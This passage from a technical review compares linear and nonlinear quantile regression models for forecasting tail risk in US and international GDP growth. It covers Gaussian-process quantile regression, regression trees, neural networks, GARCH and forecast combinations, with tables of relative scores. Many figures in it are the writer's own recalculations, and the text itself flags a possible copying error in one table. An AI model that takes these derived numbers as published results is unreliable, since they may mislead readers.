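| Polynomials | Ridge | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Polynomials | Horseshoe | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Polynomials | Normal-gamma | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
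| Polynomials | Lasso | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Polynomials | Dirichlet-Laplace | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Splines | Ridge | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Splines | Horseshoe | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Splines | Normal-gamma | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| Splines | Lasso | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
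| Splines | Dirichlet-Laplace | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

(The Dirichlet-Laplace models with polynomials and with a Gaussian process have the same one-year scores in two of the three columns, so one of those rows may contain a copying error.)

GP-QR with ridge is the only model that beats linear ridge in all six columns. The horseshoe version is a percentage point better one quarter ahead, but its left-weighted score a year ahead is 10% worse than the linear model's. Only three of the 15 models improve on the linear model's left-weighted score one quarter ahead. All three use the Gaussian process, and they improve the score by 2% or 3%.

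Polynomials improve forecasts in the right tail but make no difference in the left. Splines mostly make forecasts worse, except with the Dirichlet-Laplace prior one quarter ahead. At single quantile levels, Prüser and Huber report gains of up to 25% for GP-QR in the right tail, but only up to 5% in the left tail, for the ridge version.

Every score in this table is relative to linear ridge, so the table doesn't directly show how much the Gaussian process lowers the loss under each prior. Relative to the fixed Minnesota prior, GP-QR with a horseshoe scores 0.96 × 0.88 = 0.84 and the linear horseshoe model scores 1.06, so adding the Gaussian process lowers the horseshoe's loss by 20%. The same calculation gives reductions of 20% for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior, 15% for normal-gamma, 3% for ridge and about zero for the lasso. One quarter ahead, the scores of the five priors range from 0.88 to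 1.12 without the Gaussian process and from 0.84 to 0.92 with it.

The Gaussian process may help the horseshoe models so much because it restores the many small linear effects that a horseshoe on β removes. With 200 predictors and a length scale from the median heuristic, it is largely a constant plus a linear function of all the predictors. Ridge already keeps the small linear effects, so it would have little left to gain. Curvature is an unlikely reason for such large gains because it would help ridge too. Polynomials show a similar pattern. They lower the horseshoe's loss by 15%, and a cubed predictor is also partly linear (a standard normal variable has a correlation of 0.77 with its own cube). Part of what looks like a nonlinear gain in the horseshoe models may therefore come from restoring linear effects.

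### Twelve points from data and shrinkage, three from the Gaussian process

One quarter ahead, linear ridge's score is 0.88 times that of the two-predictor regression, and the Gaussian process's score is 0.97 times that of linear ridge. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.85, a reduction of 15 percentage points. About 12 of those points come from a larger data set with suitable shrinkage, and 3 from the Gaussian process. The table gives the same breakdown for each tail, with the two-predictor regression set to 1.

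| Score | Linear ridge | GP-QR with ridge | Points from data and shrinkage | Points from the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, all levels | 0.88 | 0.85 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| One quarter, left-weighted | 0.84 | 0.82 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| One quarter, right-weighted | 0.91 | 0.85 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| One year, all levels | 0.87 | 0.84 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| One year, left-weighted | 0.87 | 0.85 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
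| One year, right-weighted | 0.87 | 0.82 | 12.6 | 5.2 |

The published ratios are rounded to two decimals, so each entry in the last two columns could be off by up to about a percentage point. For the left tail one quarter ahead, that error would be more than half of the Gaussian process's contribution. The Gaussian process's share of the total gain is largest in the right tail one quarter ahead, at over a third. Prüser and Huber similarly conclude that linear models with many predictors are sufficient for the left tail, while nonlinear models improve forecasts of the right tail.

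### Two crises

The gains are concentrated in the second half of the hold-out period, from 2006Q2 to 2021Q3, which includes the financial crisis and the pandemic. The scores for that half, relative to linear ridge, were as follows.

| Model | One quarter, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted | One year, all levels | Left-weighted | Right-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
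| Gaussian process, horseshoe | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian process, lasso | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Polynomials, ridge | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Splines, ridge | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In the second half, polynomials beat the Gaussian process in most columns, and splines have the best left-tail forecasts. But both do poorly in the calmer first half, where their scores can be roughly estimated. If 60% of linear ridge's total loss fell in the second half, the first-half scores one quarter ahead must have been about 1.00 for the Gaussian process, 1.09 for polynomials and 1.26 for splines, all with ridge. A larger second-half share would imply even worse first-half scores. The advantage of GP-QR with ridge is that it loses almost no accuracy in calm years.

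Prüser and Huber also plot cumulative scores quarter by quarter, and these show the same pattern. GP-QR with the ridge or horseshoe prior improved relative to the linear model during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The version with the Dirichlet-Laplace prior had an early lead but lost it in the financial crisis, and had already lost it by the 2001 recession in the tail-weighted scores.

A single quarter can strongly affect the results of this test. US GDP fell at an annual rate of about 31% in 2020Q2 and rose at about 34% in 2020Q3. Suppose the forecast of the 95% quantile is 6.5% in every quarter, and growth in the other 120 quarters is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

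- The 120 ordinary quarters add about 0.25 each to the loss at τ = 0.95, or 30 in total.
- The slump adds 0.05 × 37.5, or 1.9.
- The rebound adds 0.95 × 27.5, or 26.

The rebound quarter accounts for 45% of the total loss. Raising the forecast for that quarter alone by 3.6 points would lower the average score by 6%, which equals GP-QR's gain in the right-weighted score. Matching the 25% gain would require raising the forecast by about 15 points.

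The rebound may also explain why the right tail gains more than the left. The pandemic reached the US economy in the last weeks of 2020Q1, so the predictors for the slump came from a mostly ordinary quarter, and no function of them could have anticipated a lockdown. The predictors for the rebound came from a quarter in which many series had moved further than ever before. A model can then raise its high quantiles, and the loss at τ = 0.95 penalizes overshooting only lightly. Squared predictors make this easy because they grow after any extreme movement, up or down. The linear model had also left more room for improvement on the right, where it had gained only 9.5 points over two predictors, compared with 15.9 on the left.

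But the Gaussian process cannot have learned the rebound from earlier ones. If 50 of 200 predictors stand ten standard deviations from their means, the kernel value between that quarter and an ordinary one is about 0.001, so g is close to zero and the forecast is almost entirely the linear part. Any gain in 2020Q3 would then have to come from a different β. When g fits part of a slope during estimation, β becomes smaller, and an extreme predictor value moves the forecast less. That would help after a collapse, when a linear model tends to forecast further collapse. This damping has little to do with nonlinearity, and it may also have helped the factor model of Chernis and colleagues.

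### How strong is the evidence?

Over the full hold-out period, none of the nonlinear models differs significantly from linear ridge. For GP-QR with ridge, Prüser and Huber report p-values between 0.1 and 0.2.

Two or three quarters alone could produce p-values of this size. If two models' scores differ by the same amount in k quarters and are equal in all the others, the Diebold-Mariano ratio is about √k, however large the difference is. One quarter gives a ratio of 1, which is far from significant. Two quarters give about 1.4 and three give about 1.7, with p-values of about 0.16 and 0.08. Small gains spread over many noisy quarters could produce the same p-values, so the test can't distinguish them from gains confined to two or three quarters.

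From 2006Q2 on, GP-QR with ridge has significant gains in the tail-weighted scores, reaching 7% one quarter ahead in the score that weights both tails. By the same argument, the gain probably came from at least three quarters and not from the rebound alone. The polynomial model's 17% gain in the right tail over the same period is larger but not significant, which suggests that one or two quarters account for most of it. Prüser and Huber chose this subsample because it was volatile, after finding limited gains in the full sample, so a p-value calculated as if the period had been fixed in advance is too low.

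Comparing 15 models can also make the best one look better than it is. For GP-QR with ridge, a gain of 3% with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2 implies a standard error of about 2%. If 15 models had no real advantage and independent errors of that size, the best of them would still appear 3.5% better than linear ridge on average. These models share data and methods, so their errors are correlated. If they behaved like five independent models, the best would appear 2.3% better on average. The best observed gain one quarter ahead is 4%. The average of the 15 scores is 1.035, so the nonlinear models did worse than linear ridge on average.

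However, the gains from GP-QR with ridge are more credible than if it had simply been picked as the best of 15. Ridge had already performed best among the linear models, so it was the natural prior to use in GP-QR, and the gains appear at both horizons and in both tails. The horseshoe's one-point lead one quarter ahead is less credible because it disappears at the longer horizon.

Prüser and Huber conclude that simple priors "such as the LASSO or Ridge", combined with Gaussian processes, give the most precise forecasts. Their results support this only for ridge. The lasso version scored 1.04 one quarter ahead and 1.01 a year ahead, and elsewhere they call it the weakest specification. They also say it excels in recessions, but its one-quarter-ahead score from 2006Q2 on was 1.06. The lasso is a good prior for the linear model, and they seem to have carried that result over to the nonlinear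 one.

### How much the priors shrank each part

Prüser and Huber's measure of shrinkage, the average logarithm of the prior variance, is lower for γ than for β in almost every model. The main exception is the spline model with a Dirichlet-Laplace prior in the right tail, which shrinks β heavily and γ, the nonlinear part, less. It is also the only spline model with good right-tail forecasts one quarter ahead. Shrinkage stays fairly stable over time except in GP-QR, where it falls noticeably from 2013 on.

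The ranking of the linear models fits Prüser and Huber's case for dense models well. The nonlinear ranking does so less well, because the Gaussian process greatly improved forecasts with the horseshoe prior but not with the lasso. Prüser and Huber suggest that the lasso shrinks away useful information in the basis functions.

The shrinkage measurements also suggest that the nonlinear part may be small. At τ = 0.90, the averages for GP-QR lie between −9.5 and −6 under every prior, which means standard deviations of at most 0.05. Under ridge, all coefficients in γ have the same prior variance ω, so g has a prior standard deviation of √(ωv) in each quarter, where v is the variance in the kernel. If v is 1 and growth is in per cent, g would typically move the 90% quantile by no more than 0.05 points. If v is 1 and the predictors are standardised, the linear part has a prior variance at least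 200 times as large as that of g, because it sums over about 200 predictors.

It is hard to see how such a small function could lower the right-weighted score by 6%. Either v is well above 1, or the Gaussian process improved the forecasts mainly by changing β. The main text does not report v, so the published results do not show which explanation is correct.

To see which predictors influenced the forecasts, Prüser and Huber also regressed each model's quantile forecasts on the predictors and set the small coefficients to zero.

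- In the left tail, the linear models had almost no predictors left. The exception was real money growth under the normal-gamma prior, with slower money growth going with a lower 10% quantile. In GP-QR, private fixed investment stood out under three of the priors.
- At the median, GP-QR's forecasts depended on money growth under every prior, and negatively.
- In the right tail, many more predictors remained, including short-term unemployment, initial unemployment claims and money growth.

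So a rebound forecast uses more of the data set than a slump forecast does. But the regression gives only the best linear summary of each forecast and therefore cannot show where the slope of g changes.

### One kernel and revised data

Prüser and Huber vary the priors and the form of the nonlinear part but keep the kernel fixed. They took the median heuristic from a 2017 paper by Arin and co-authors on support vector data description, a method for detecting outliers. They report no results for another kernel or length scale in the article, and they mention none when they refer to the online appendix. The appendix material they describe consists of derivations, significance tests for the quantile scores, further shrinkage results, one-year versions of the figures and a list of the series.

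This is a serious gap because the study's Gaussian process adds only about three points. With this many predictors, the length scale can determine whether g is nearly linear or nearly a set of dummy variables. Prüser (2023) deposited the data in a public archive, so other researchers could repeat the forecasts with length scales half and twice as long, or with one length scale for financial series and another for the rest. The right-tail gain would be more credible if it stayed at 5% or 6% under all of these settings. If the gain also remained when g was restricted to a linear function, it would not be due to nonlinearity.

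Prüser and Huber's forecasts also appear to use one revised version of the data, since the article describes no sequence of earlier releases. A forecaster in 2008 had only first estimates of output and employment, which statisticians later corrected. Both the linear and the nonlinear models benefit from the corrections, so using first estimates may not change the ratio between them much. The 12 points from the larger data set are more likely to change, because much of that data set measures real activity and is subject to revision. Distances between quarters would also be noisier in first estimates, which would make it harder to detect a crisis in progress with a kernel.

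In early 2021 the Federal Reserve widened its definition of M1 to include savings deposits and applied the change from May 2020 on. As a result, the published series roughly triples in 2020Q2, just before the largest rebound in the sample, a jump that nobody forecasting in the summer of 2020 could have seen. Real M1 growth is one of the predictors that Prüser and Huber single out as robust. Unless they adjusted the series, the linear models multiplied an enormous artificial value by a coefficient in the quarter that matters most for the right tail, and a model with a smaller coefficient would have had an advantage unrelated to the economy.

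In *Forecasting macroeconomic tail risk in real time*, Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler (2025) have since forecast US output, employment, inflation and consumer sentiment in real time, adding news text to the economic indicators. They found that forecasts were better with methods that capture nonlinearities specific to each quantile, which suggests that gains from nonlinear models do not depend entirely on revised data.

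## When nonlinear quantile models beat linear ones in other data

For US growth, Prüser and Huber gained about 12 points from more data with suitable shrinkage and about 3 from the Gaussian process. Tests on other data mostly use regression trees or neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. They are still relevant to whether nonlinearity helps once a linear model has suitable shrinkage, but several use a linear benchmark without shrinkage. Nonlinear models nearly always include a prior or a penalty, so if one beats that benchmark, the prior or penalty alone may be responsible.

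### More outcomes in the tail

A curve in the tail needs tail outcomes to learn from, and one country's quarterly record has very few. Clark, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*, pool 11 advanced economies, with data from 1975 to 2021. For each τ, growth in country i is

yᵢₜ = gᵢ(xᵢₜ) + xᵢₜ′βᵢ + cᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ,

with an asymmetric Laplace error. This is close to GP-QR, but g is a sum of 250 small regression trees, and a common factor f moves growth in every country at once. They also tried versions with only the trees or only the linear part, and versions without the factor. The predictors are lagged growth and the European Central Bank's index of financial stress, either for the country itself or for all 11 countries.

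The forecasts start in 1990. The benchmark is the two-predictor regression of *Vulnerable Growth*, fitted without shrinkage. The best model overall used trees without a linear part, data for all countries, and the common factor. The table gives its results, with scores relative to the benchmark.

| Score | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | Best in all 11 countries | Best in all 11 countries |
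| Left-weighted | Beats the benchmark in 10 countries (US: 1.02) | Beats the benchmark in 8 countries (worst: UK, 1.08) |
| Right-weighted | Best in all 11 countries (Italy 0.80, France 0.81) | Best in all 11 countries (France 0.70, Italy 0.74) |

The model differs from the benchmark in four ways: it is nonlinear, and it adds a prior, foreign data and a common factor. The linear versions help to separate the effects of these differences. One linear version included foreign data and the factor, and used a horseshoe prior that pulls each country's coefficients on its own predictors towards an average across countries. It forecast the left tail one quarter ahead about as well as the trees did. Another linear version, with domestic predictors only, matched the trees in the right tail at both horizons. The trees beat every shrunk linear model only in the left tail a year ahead, and for the US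 they did not beat even the unshrunk benchmark in that forecast.

Pooling countries also adds less information than it would if their shocks were independent. Eleven countries over 128 quarters give 1,408 outcomes, of which about 70 should fall below a correct 5% forecast. But Clark and colleagues estimate that the common factor accounts for 77% to 87% of the variance of the shocks at τ = 0.05, depending on the country, compared with 38% to 63% at τ = 0.25. If the shocks in any two countries have a correlation of 0.8, 11 countries give about as much information about a common level as 1.2 independent ones.

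Financial data don't have this problem because they arrive daily. In 5,000 trading days, about 250 returns should fall below a forecast of the 5% quantile. For a regression with five coefficients, that is 50 per coefficient, well above the rule of thumb of 15 or 20. An unshrunk linear quantile regression is therefore a fair benchmark for nonlinear models in daily data, but not in quarterly data.

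Andreani (2024), in *On Quantile Regression Forests for Modelling Mixed-Frequency and Longitudinal Data*, forecasts value-at-risk, the loss that an investment exceeds with a given small probability, for Brent crude, West Texas crude and heating oil at probabilities of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The forecasts come from a random forest whose predictors can have different frequencies, such as monthly and daily. Andreani reports that they pass the usual statistical checks and are more accurate than those of popular models. This is encouraging for nonlinear quantile models in large samples, but it is only limited evidence about Gaussian processes, which assume a smooth function rather than the step function that a forest fits.

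Gaussian processes have been used to forecast sporadic demand, such as orders for spare parts, where most periods have no sales. In 2025, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani proposed a model in which an unobserved Gaussian process determines the parameters of a distribution with a spike at zero and a long right tail. A retailer can use the high quantiles of that distribution to decide how much stock to hold. They compared the model with other methods for sporadic series but not with linear quantile regression, so their results don't show whether nonlinear quantile models predict better than linear ones. The most direct comparison of the two outside economics is still the one by Takeuchi and colleagues, in which most trials had no clear winner.

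### More predictors

*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest linear benchmark in this literature. Its main target is the monthly change in US unemployment, forecast one month ahead from 130 predictors. The bad outcomes are in the right tail, which contains large increases in unemployment.

Chi and colleagues compare linear quantile regression with neural networks that have up to two hidden layers of two, four or eight units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function with slope 1 above zero and slope α below it, so the network is linear when α = 1. They put a ridge penalty on all the weights and choose the penalty and the architecture separately for each τ, using forecasts for 1980 to 1999. They keep these choices fixed in the test, which starts in 2000, but re-estimate the weights every month.

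The test losses in the table are calculated from the published losses and are relative to a forecast that ignores the predictors and always predicts the past quantile. The first two rows use the amount of shrinkage that did best before 2000, and the last two use none.

| Model | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shrunk | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
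| Network, shrunk | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Linear, unshrunk | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| Network, unshrunk | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

At τ = 0.95, shrinkage improves the linear model from 28% worse than the constant forecast to 28% better. Allowing nonlinearity has a much smaller and less consistent effect, with the network better at τ = 0.90 but worse at τ = 0.95.

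Even the gap at the 0.95 quantile has little to do with the network's ability to fit curves. On the 1980–1999 data, two neighbouring amounts of shrinkage gave the network almost identical losses. The one with the slightly lower loss scored 0.83 in the test, while the other would have scored 0.71, matching the linear model. The linear model's 28% gain has a standard error of about 13 points, so differences of a few points between the two models are not meaningful.

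A network can also differ from ridge regression without bending at all. Take a network with one hidden layer and α = 1, so that its forecast is x′β plus a constant, where β is the product of the weights in the two layers. The penalty applies to the squared weights in each layer. The cheapest way to produce a given β splits its size evenly between the layers, and the total penalty is then proportional to

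2·‖β‖, where ridge regression has ‖β‖².

The first penalty can set the whole of β to zero, while ridge only makes it smaller. A network that beats ridge regression may therefore do so because of its penalty rather than its nonlinearity. Similarly, in GP-QR, the Gaussian process may improve a horseshoe model by restoring small linear effects that the horseshoe prior shrank.

Chi and colleagues also forecast the change in unemployment over the next year and the growth of industrial production next month. In both cases, the charts for the nonlinear and linear versions are nearly identical. But their networks are small, combining only eight piecewise-linear functions, and the comparison ignores data revisions and differences in publication dates. A Gaussian process with a well-chosen length scale could still find patterns that these networks miss.

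Ortiz and Rodrigo used this ridge regression as the benchmark for forecasting average US growth over the next four quarters from 123 predictors, citing its performance against deep quantile networks on the same panel. But the scores published by Chi and colleagues are for monthly unemployment, and Ortiz and Rodrigo's main comparisons include no nonlinear model. It is therefore unclear whether a network or a Gaussian process would beat ridge on their 70 targets.

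Their results do show how much the details of the shrinkage matter. They chose separate penalties for the low, middle and high quantiles, using data ending in 2007. For each, they took the heaviest penalty that validation could not distinguish from the best one, which gave 0.56 for the low quantiles and 100 for the others. At 100, the 123 series barely affect the forecast. When they instead took the penalties with the lowest validation loss, those for the middle and high quantiles fell to 5.6 and 0.32. The loss of the benchmark with financial conditions was then 2.4% lower than before in the middle of the distribution. Too much shrinkage can therefore make a benchmark too weak, as can too little.

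The financial conditions index enters their model without a penalty. Adding it to the 123 series lowered the loss for τ between 0.05 and 0.25 by 16%, but made forecasts of the middle and high quantiles slightly worse. This single linear predictor improved left-tail forecasts far more than any nonlinear term in Prüser and Huber's test.

Ortiz and Rodrigo added an index of disagreement at the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, built from the published minutes. It lowered the total loss by 4.1% when they left its coefficient unpenalised. When they penalised it like the other 123 series, the gain fell to 0.03%, and in the low quantiles the median coefficient was 7% of its unpenalised size. A single ridge variance suits a large group of correlated series, which can share an effect, but it can nearly remove a useful predictor that isn't correlated with the others. Before adding a Gaussian process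 to a large model, it would make sense to try a looser prior on the few predictors that economists already trust.

*Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by selecting predictors. It keeps those whose correlation with a given quantile of US growth remains after controlling for the others. It finds that financial, labour-market and housing variables drive downside risk, and that their importance changes over time. The paper uses machine learning to choose the predictors, so it supports using richer data more than it supports using nonlinear models. The changes in importance are also hard to reconcile with a model, linear or not, that keeps one set of coefficients for fifty years.

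### Calm quarters and crises

In quiet times, the nonlinear models' forecasts hardly differ from the linear ones. Clark and colleagues plot forecast quantiles for the US, Italy and Sweden in selected quarters. The linear and tree models gave almost the same forecasts in 2006Q2 and 2012Q2, but differed in 2009Q1, especially in the left tail. The financial crisis slightly improved the trees' relative scores one quarter ahead, generally without changing the ranking. An earlier study by some of the same economists put trees into a vector autoregression and also found that they helped in crises, but in normal periods they helped little and sometimes made forecasts worse.

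The pandemic had a larger effect. In several countries, a linear quantile regression with foreign data forecast the right tail well until 2020. Its forecasts for 2020Q4 were far too high because growth in the previous quarter had been enormous and the model multiplied it by a fixed coefficient. If the coefficient on lagged growth is 0.3 in the 95% quantile, a jump in lagged growth from 2.5% to 34% raises the forecast by 9.5 points. A tree treats all values above its highest threshold alike, so 34% has the same effect as a value just above that threshold. The tree forecasts therefore stayed moderate, and growth did slow.

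This advantage is real, but it comes from an unusual kind of nonlinearity. A linear regression with lagged growth capped at its pre-2020 range would behave in much the same way while staying linear inside that range. If most of the trees' right-tail gain comes from capping, a forecaster can get that part of the gain from a linear model with little extra work.

GP-QR would not have this protection, because its linear part carries the full effect of an extreme predictor value into the forecast. In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, the version closest to GP-QR has both a linear part and trees. Its forecasts generally lay between those of the other two versions, and it did not do as well as the trees alone. A linear part is useful when financial conditions become tighter than ever before, since the 5% forecast should then keep falling, but harmful when a predictor jumps for reasons unlikely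 to repeat. The same prior on β applies in both cases.

The trees have their own weakness after an outlier, because their prior gives g a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range of past growth. The standard deviation is 5 points when the range is 20 points, and about 16 when the range is 65, roughly the US range once the data include 2020. A single slump and rebound can therefore triple how far the prior lets g vary in every later quarter, including calm ones.

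A newer test covers more countries and puts less weight on the years before the financial crisis. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, forecast growth in 18 countries from 2010Q1 to 2023Q3. They compare the tree model of Clark and colleagues with three linear quantile regressions, which use past growth, inflation, equity prices, exchange rates and interest rates. The linear coefficients drift over time. With the settings used, old data lose a tenth of their influence each quarter, so the effective memory is about ten quarters. The linear regressions are not strong benchmarks, because ten quarters is very short for estimating seven to nine coefficients of a tail quantile.

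The linear models beat the trees in forecasts of quarterly growth for most of the 2010s, but their relative scores deteriorated sharply after 2020. By the end of the sample, two of them had a total loss 3% higher than the trees', and the third had one 8% higher. The total adds up losses in percentage points across all countries, so countries with large swings in 2020 weigh the most. The simplest linear model still beat the trees in six of the 18 countries, but it was 23% worse in the US. If the evaluation had stopped in 2019 instead of 2023, it would have favored the linear models.

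Much of the gain from the Gaussian-process factor model of Chernis and colleagues also came from the pandemic. Thus, for three types of nonlinear model, much of the advantage over linear models comes from a few extreme quarters with a known and unusual cause. Before 2020 the advantage is smaller, and in some comparisons the linear models do better.

### One quarter or one year ahead

Clark and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity matters more at longer horizons. In the version that combines a linear part with trees, the trees' share of explained variance generally exceeds 50% one quarter ahead and is higher still at four quarters for almost every country and quantile. But trees can approximate a straight line, as the paper points out, so they may be capturing effects that the linear part could have captured, and a high share is not evidence that the relationship is nonlinear.

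For their one-year scores, Clark and colleagues forecast each of the next four quarters separately, then build the distribution of average growth as if the four forecast errors were independent. If errors in neighbouring quarters instead had a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation fell by the same factor with each further quarter, the standard deviation of average growth would be 0.62 times the quarterly one, not 0.5 times. The forecast distribution would then be about a fifth too narrow and its 5% quantile too high. They expect the problem to be small because growth is not very persistent, and their checks with other forecasting schemes gave almost identical scores.

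Kobayashi and colleagues seem at first to find the opposite. In the table, which gives all scores relative to the tree model, their three linear models beat the trees by 13% to 20% for growth over four quarters. The two combinations in the last columns use both the linear models and the trees.

| Forecast | Linear 1 | Linear 2 | Linear 3 | Combined by country | Combined jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
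| Quarterly growth, 18 countries | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Four-quarter growth, 18 countries | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Quarterly growth, US only | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

However, the target in Kobayashi and colleagues' model is growth over the four quarters up to t, and one of the predictors is the same quantity a quarter earlier, so this is not a forecast made a year in advance. The two share three quarters, so even if quarterly growth were pure noise, they would have a correlation of 0.75 and the relationship would be exactly linear on average. A linear model can represent that relationship exactly, while a sum of steps can only approximate it. The result in the second row therefore reflects the overlapping data more than the forecast horizon.

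There is little evidence that nonlinear quantile models help more at a one-year horizon than at a one-quarter horizon. In Prüser and Huber's US data, the Gaussian process improved on the linear model by about as much at both horizons. Chi and colleagues found no visible difference between neural networks and linear models when forecasting unemployment a year ahead.

### The bad tail and the good tail

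Economists usually expect a nonlinear relationship in the lower tail of growth, because that is where a credit crunch would reinforce itself. The US estimates by Clark and colleagues at first support this. With only domestic predictors, the 5% and 10% quantiles of growth fall gently as financial stress rises to about 1.5 on the index, then much more steeply, and finally level off. The relationship is nearly linear towards the middle of the distribution.

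Adding the other countries' data makes the threshold much less pronounced. Some of the apparent curve in the effect of US financial stress may therefore have reflected bad news from abroad, which tends to arrive when domestic stress is already high. Small nonlinear models generally carry this risk, because a fitted function of two predictors can curve either because the true relationship does or because the model omits a third predictor that moves only in crises. A larger linear model removes the second cause, which may be why Prüser and Huber found that the Gaussian process added so little in the left tail.

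The trees' left-tail gains were largest in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, where growth has few extreme values relative to its overall spread. With only 11 countries, this is weak evidence against the idea that flexible models help most where slumps are most extreme. The pattern is consistent with a flexible function needing several comparable slumps to learn from, rather than one enormous outlier.

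In the unemployment data, the upper tail, which is the bad one, is more predictable than the lower. The shrunk linear model lowered the loss by 28% at τ = 0.95 but by only 7% at τ = 0.05, which is within the noise. The networks also needed more complexity at the high quantiles, which Chi and colleagues attribute to more information in the predictors. So the tails differ in how many predictors are useful and therefore in how much shrinkage is right, and nonlinearity isn't needed to explain this difference.

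Studies most often report large gains from nonlinear models in the right tail of growth, and the pandemic rebound accounts for much of those gains. For the US, the trees' right-tail advantage over the two-predictor regression depends partly on 2020 and 2021, but it had begun to build during or after the financial crisis.

### Combining lines and curves

If lines do better in calm quarters and trees after a shock, a forecaster might use both. Kobayashi and colleagues combine the quantile forecasts q₁, …, q₄ of their four models into a new forecast,

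Q(τ) = θ₀ₜ + θ₁ₜq₁ₜ + θ₂ₜq₂ₜ + θ₃ₜq₃ₜ + θ₄ₜq₄ₜ,

where the weights θ drift from quarter to quarter and have their own values for each τ. They need not add up to one, and they can be negative. If two linear models tend to make the same error, a negative weight on one of them can cancel it.

With weights estimated separately for each country, the combination did no better than the best linear models for quarterly growth and worse for four-quarter growth. A version that links the countries did much better. Each of its weights is a sum of at most five factors common to all countries, so evidence from one country about which model to trust affects the weights in the others. For quarterly growth, its loss was about 7% below the trees' and 11% below the best linear model's. It beat the trees in 17 of the 18 countries.

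For the US, the joint combination and the trees alone performed almost equally well. At τ = 0.1, the combination relied on a linear model through most of the US sample. At τ = 0.9, its weights shifted towards the trees after the 2020 shock in both the US and Japan. This agrees with the other US evidence, where linear models seem sufficient for slumps and the nonlinear model was useful in the recovery.

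The gain may come partly from averaging out the noise in models with very short memories. The four did not include a shrunk linear regression on many series, so the comparison does not show that a strong linear forecast would benefit from trees. But combining takes little extra work and reduces the risk of relying on the worse model, and a forecaster who has already estimated a linear ridge model and GP-QR could apply the same formula to the two. Only ten or so outcomes fall below a 5% forecast in fifty years, so weights for that level would have to rely heavily on data from neighbouring levels or other countries.

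### Volatility models as rivals

Some economists doubt that quantile regression is needed at all. A volatility model forecasts the mean and the standard deviation of growth and reads every quantile off a fixed error distribution. In the usual version, known as GARCH, the variance σ² depends on the last surprise e and its own previous value:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a·e²ₜ + b·σ²ₜ.

A simple volatility model such as GARCH has only a few parameters, which are estimated from every quarter, not just the bad ones. Brownlees and Souza (2021) tested growth-at-risk forecasts for 24 OECD countries and found that GARCH did about as well as quantile regression, if anything slightly better. A nonlinear quantile model that beats a two-predictor quantile regression therefore does not necessarily beat a simple volatility model.

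Suppose a GARCH model of growth has a mean of 2.5%, a normal standard deviation of 2.4, a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. Its 5% forecast in a normal quarter is −1.4. After growth comes in eight points below its forecast, the standard deviation rises to 3.4 and the 5% forecast drops to −3.1. The model reacts only after the first bad quarter, whereas financial conditions may tighten before it. The model also raises the 95% forecast by the same amount, and it would react in the same way if growth came in eight points above its forecast.

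*Comparison of Models for Growth-at-Risk Forecasting* reaches a different conclusion for the US. GARCH-type models did worse than quantile regression at the 5% and 10% levels. Quantile random forests and linear quantile regression were equally accurate, which is another case of a nonlinear method not improving on a linear one in the left tail of US growth.

The two results are compatible if the important difference between the models is the information they use, not their method. A plain GARCH model uses only past growth. A volatility model that also used the financial index could reproduce the sensitive left tail and steady right tail of US growth. It would estimate that pattern from all quarters, but it would have to assume the same error distribution in calm years and crises. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same predictors.

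Another alternative is to make both the mean and the error distribution flexible. Clark, Huber, Koop and Marcellino did this for US consumer price inflation in *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*. They used a Gaussian process to relate inflation to its predictors and a mixture of distributions for the errors, which can be skewed or heavy-tailed. They report substantial gains, both overall and in the left tail, and attribute most of them to the flexible mean. This is the best support in macroeconomics for using a Gaussian process in tail forecasts, although here the Gaussian process models the mean. All outcomes help to estimate the mean, so estimating it doesn't involve the shortage of data that GP-QR faces at τ = 0.05.

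The approach depends on all quantiles rising and falling together, as they do if the errors have the same distribution in every quarter. That restriction does not suit US growth, but it may do less harm for inflation. Pfarrhofer's quantile model of inflation likewise improved more from letting the scale of its errors vary over time than from any adjustment across quantiles.
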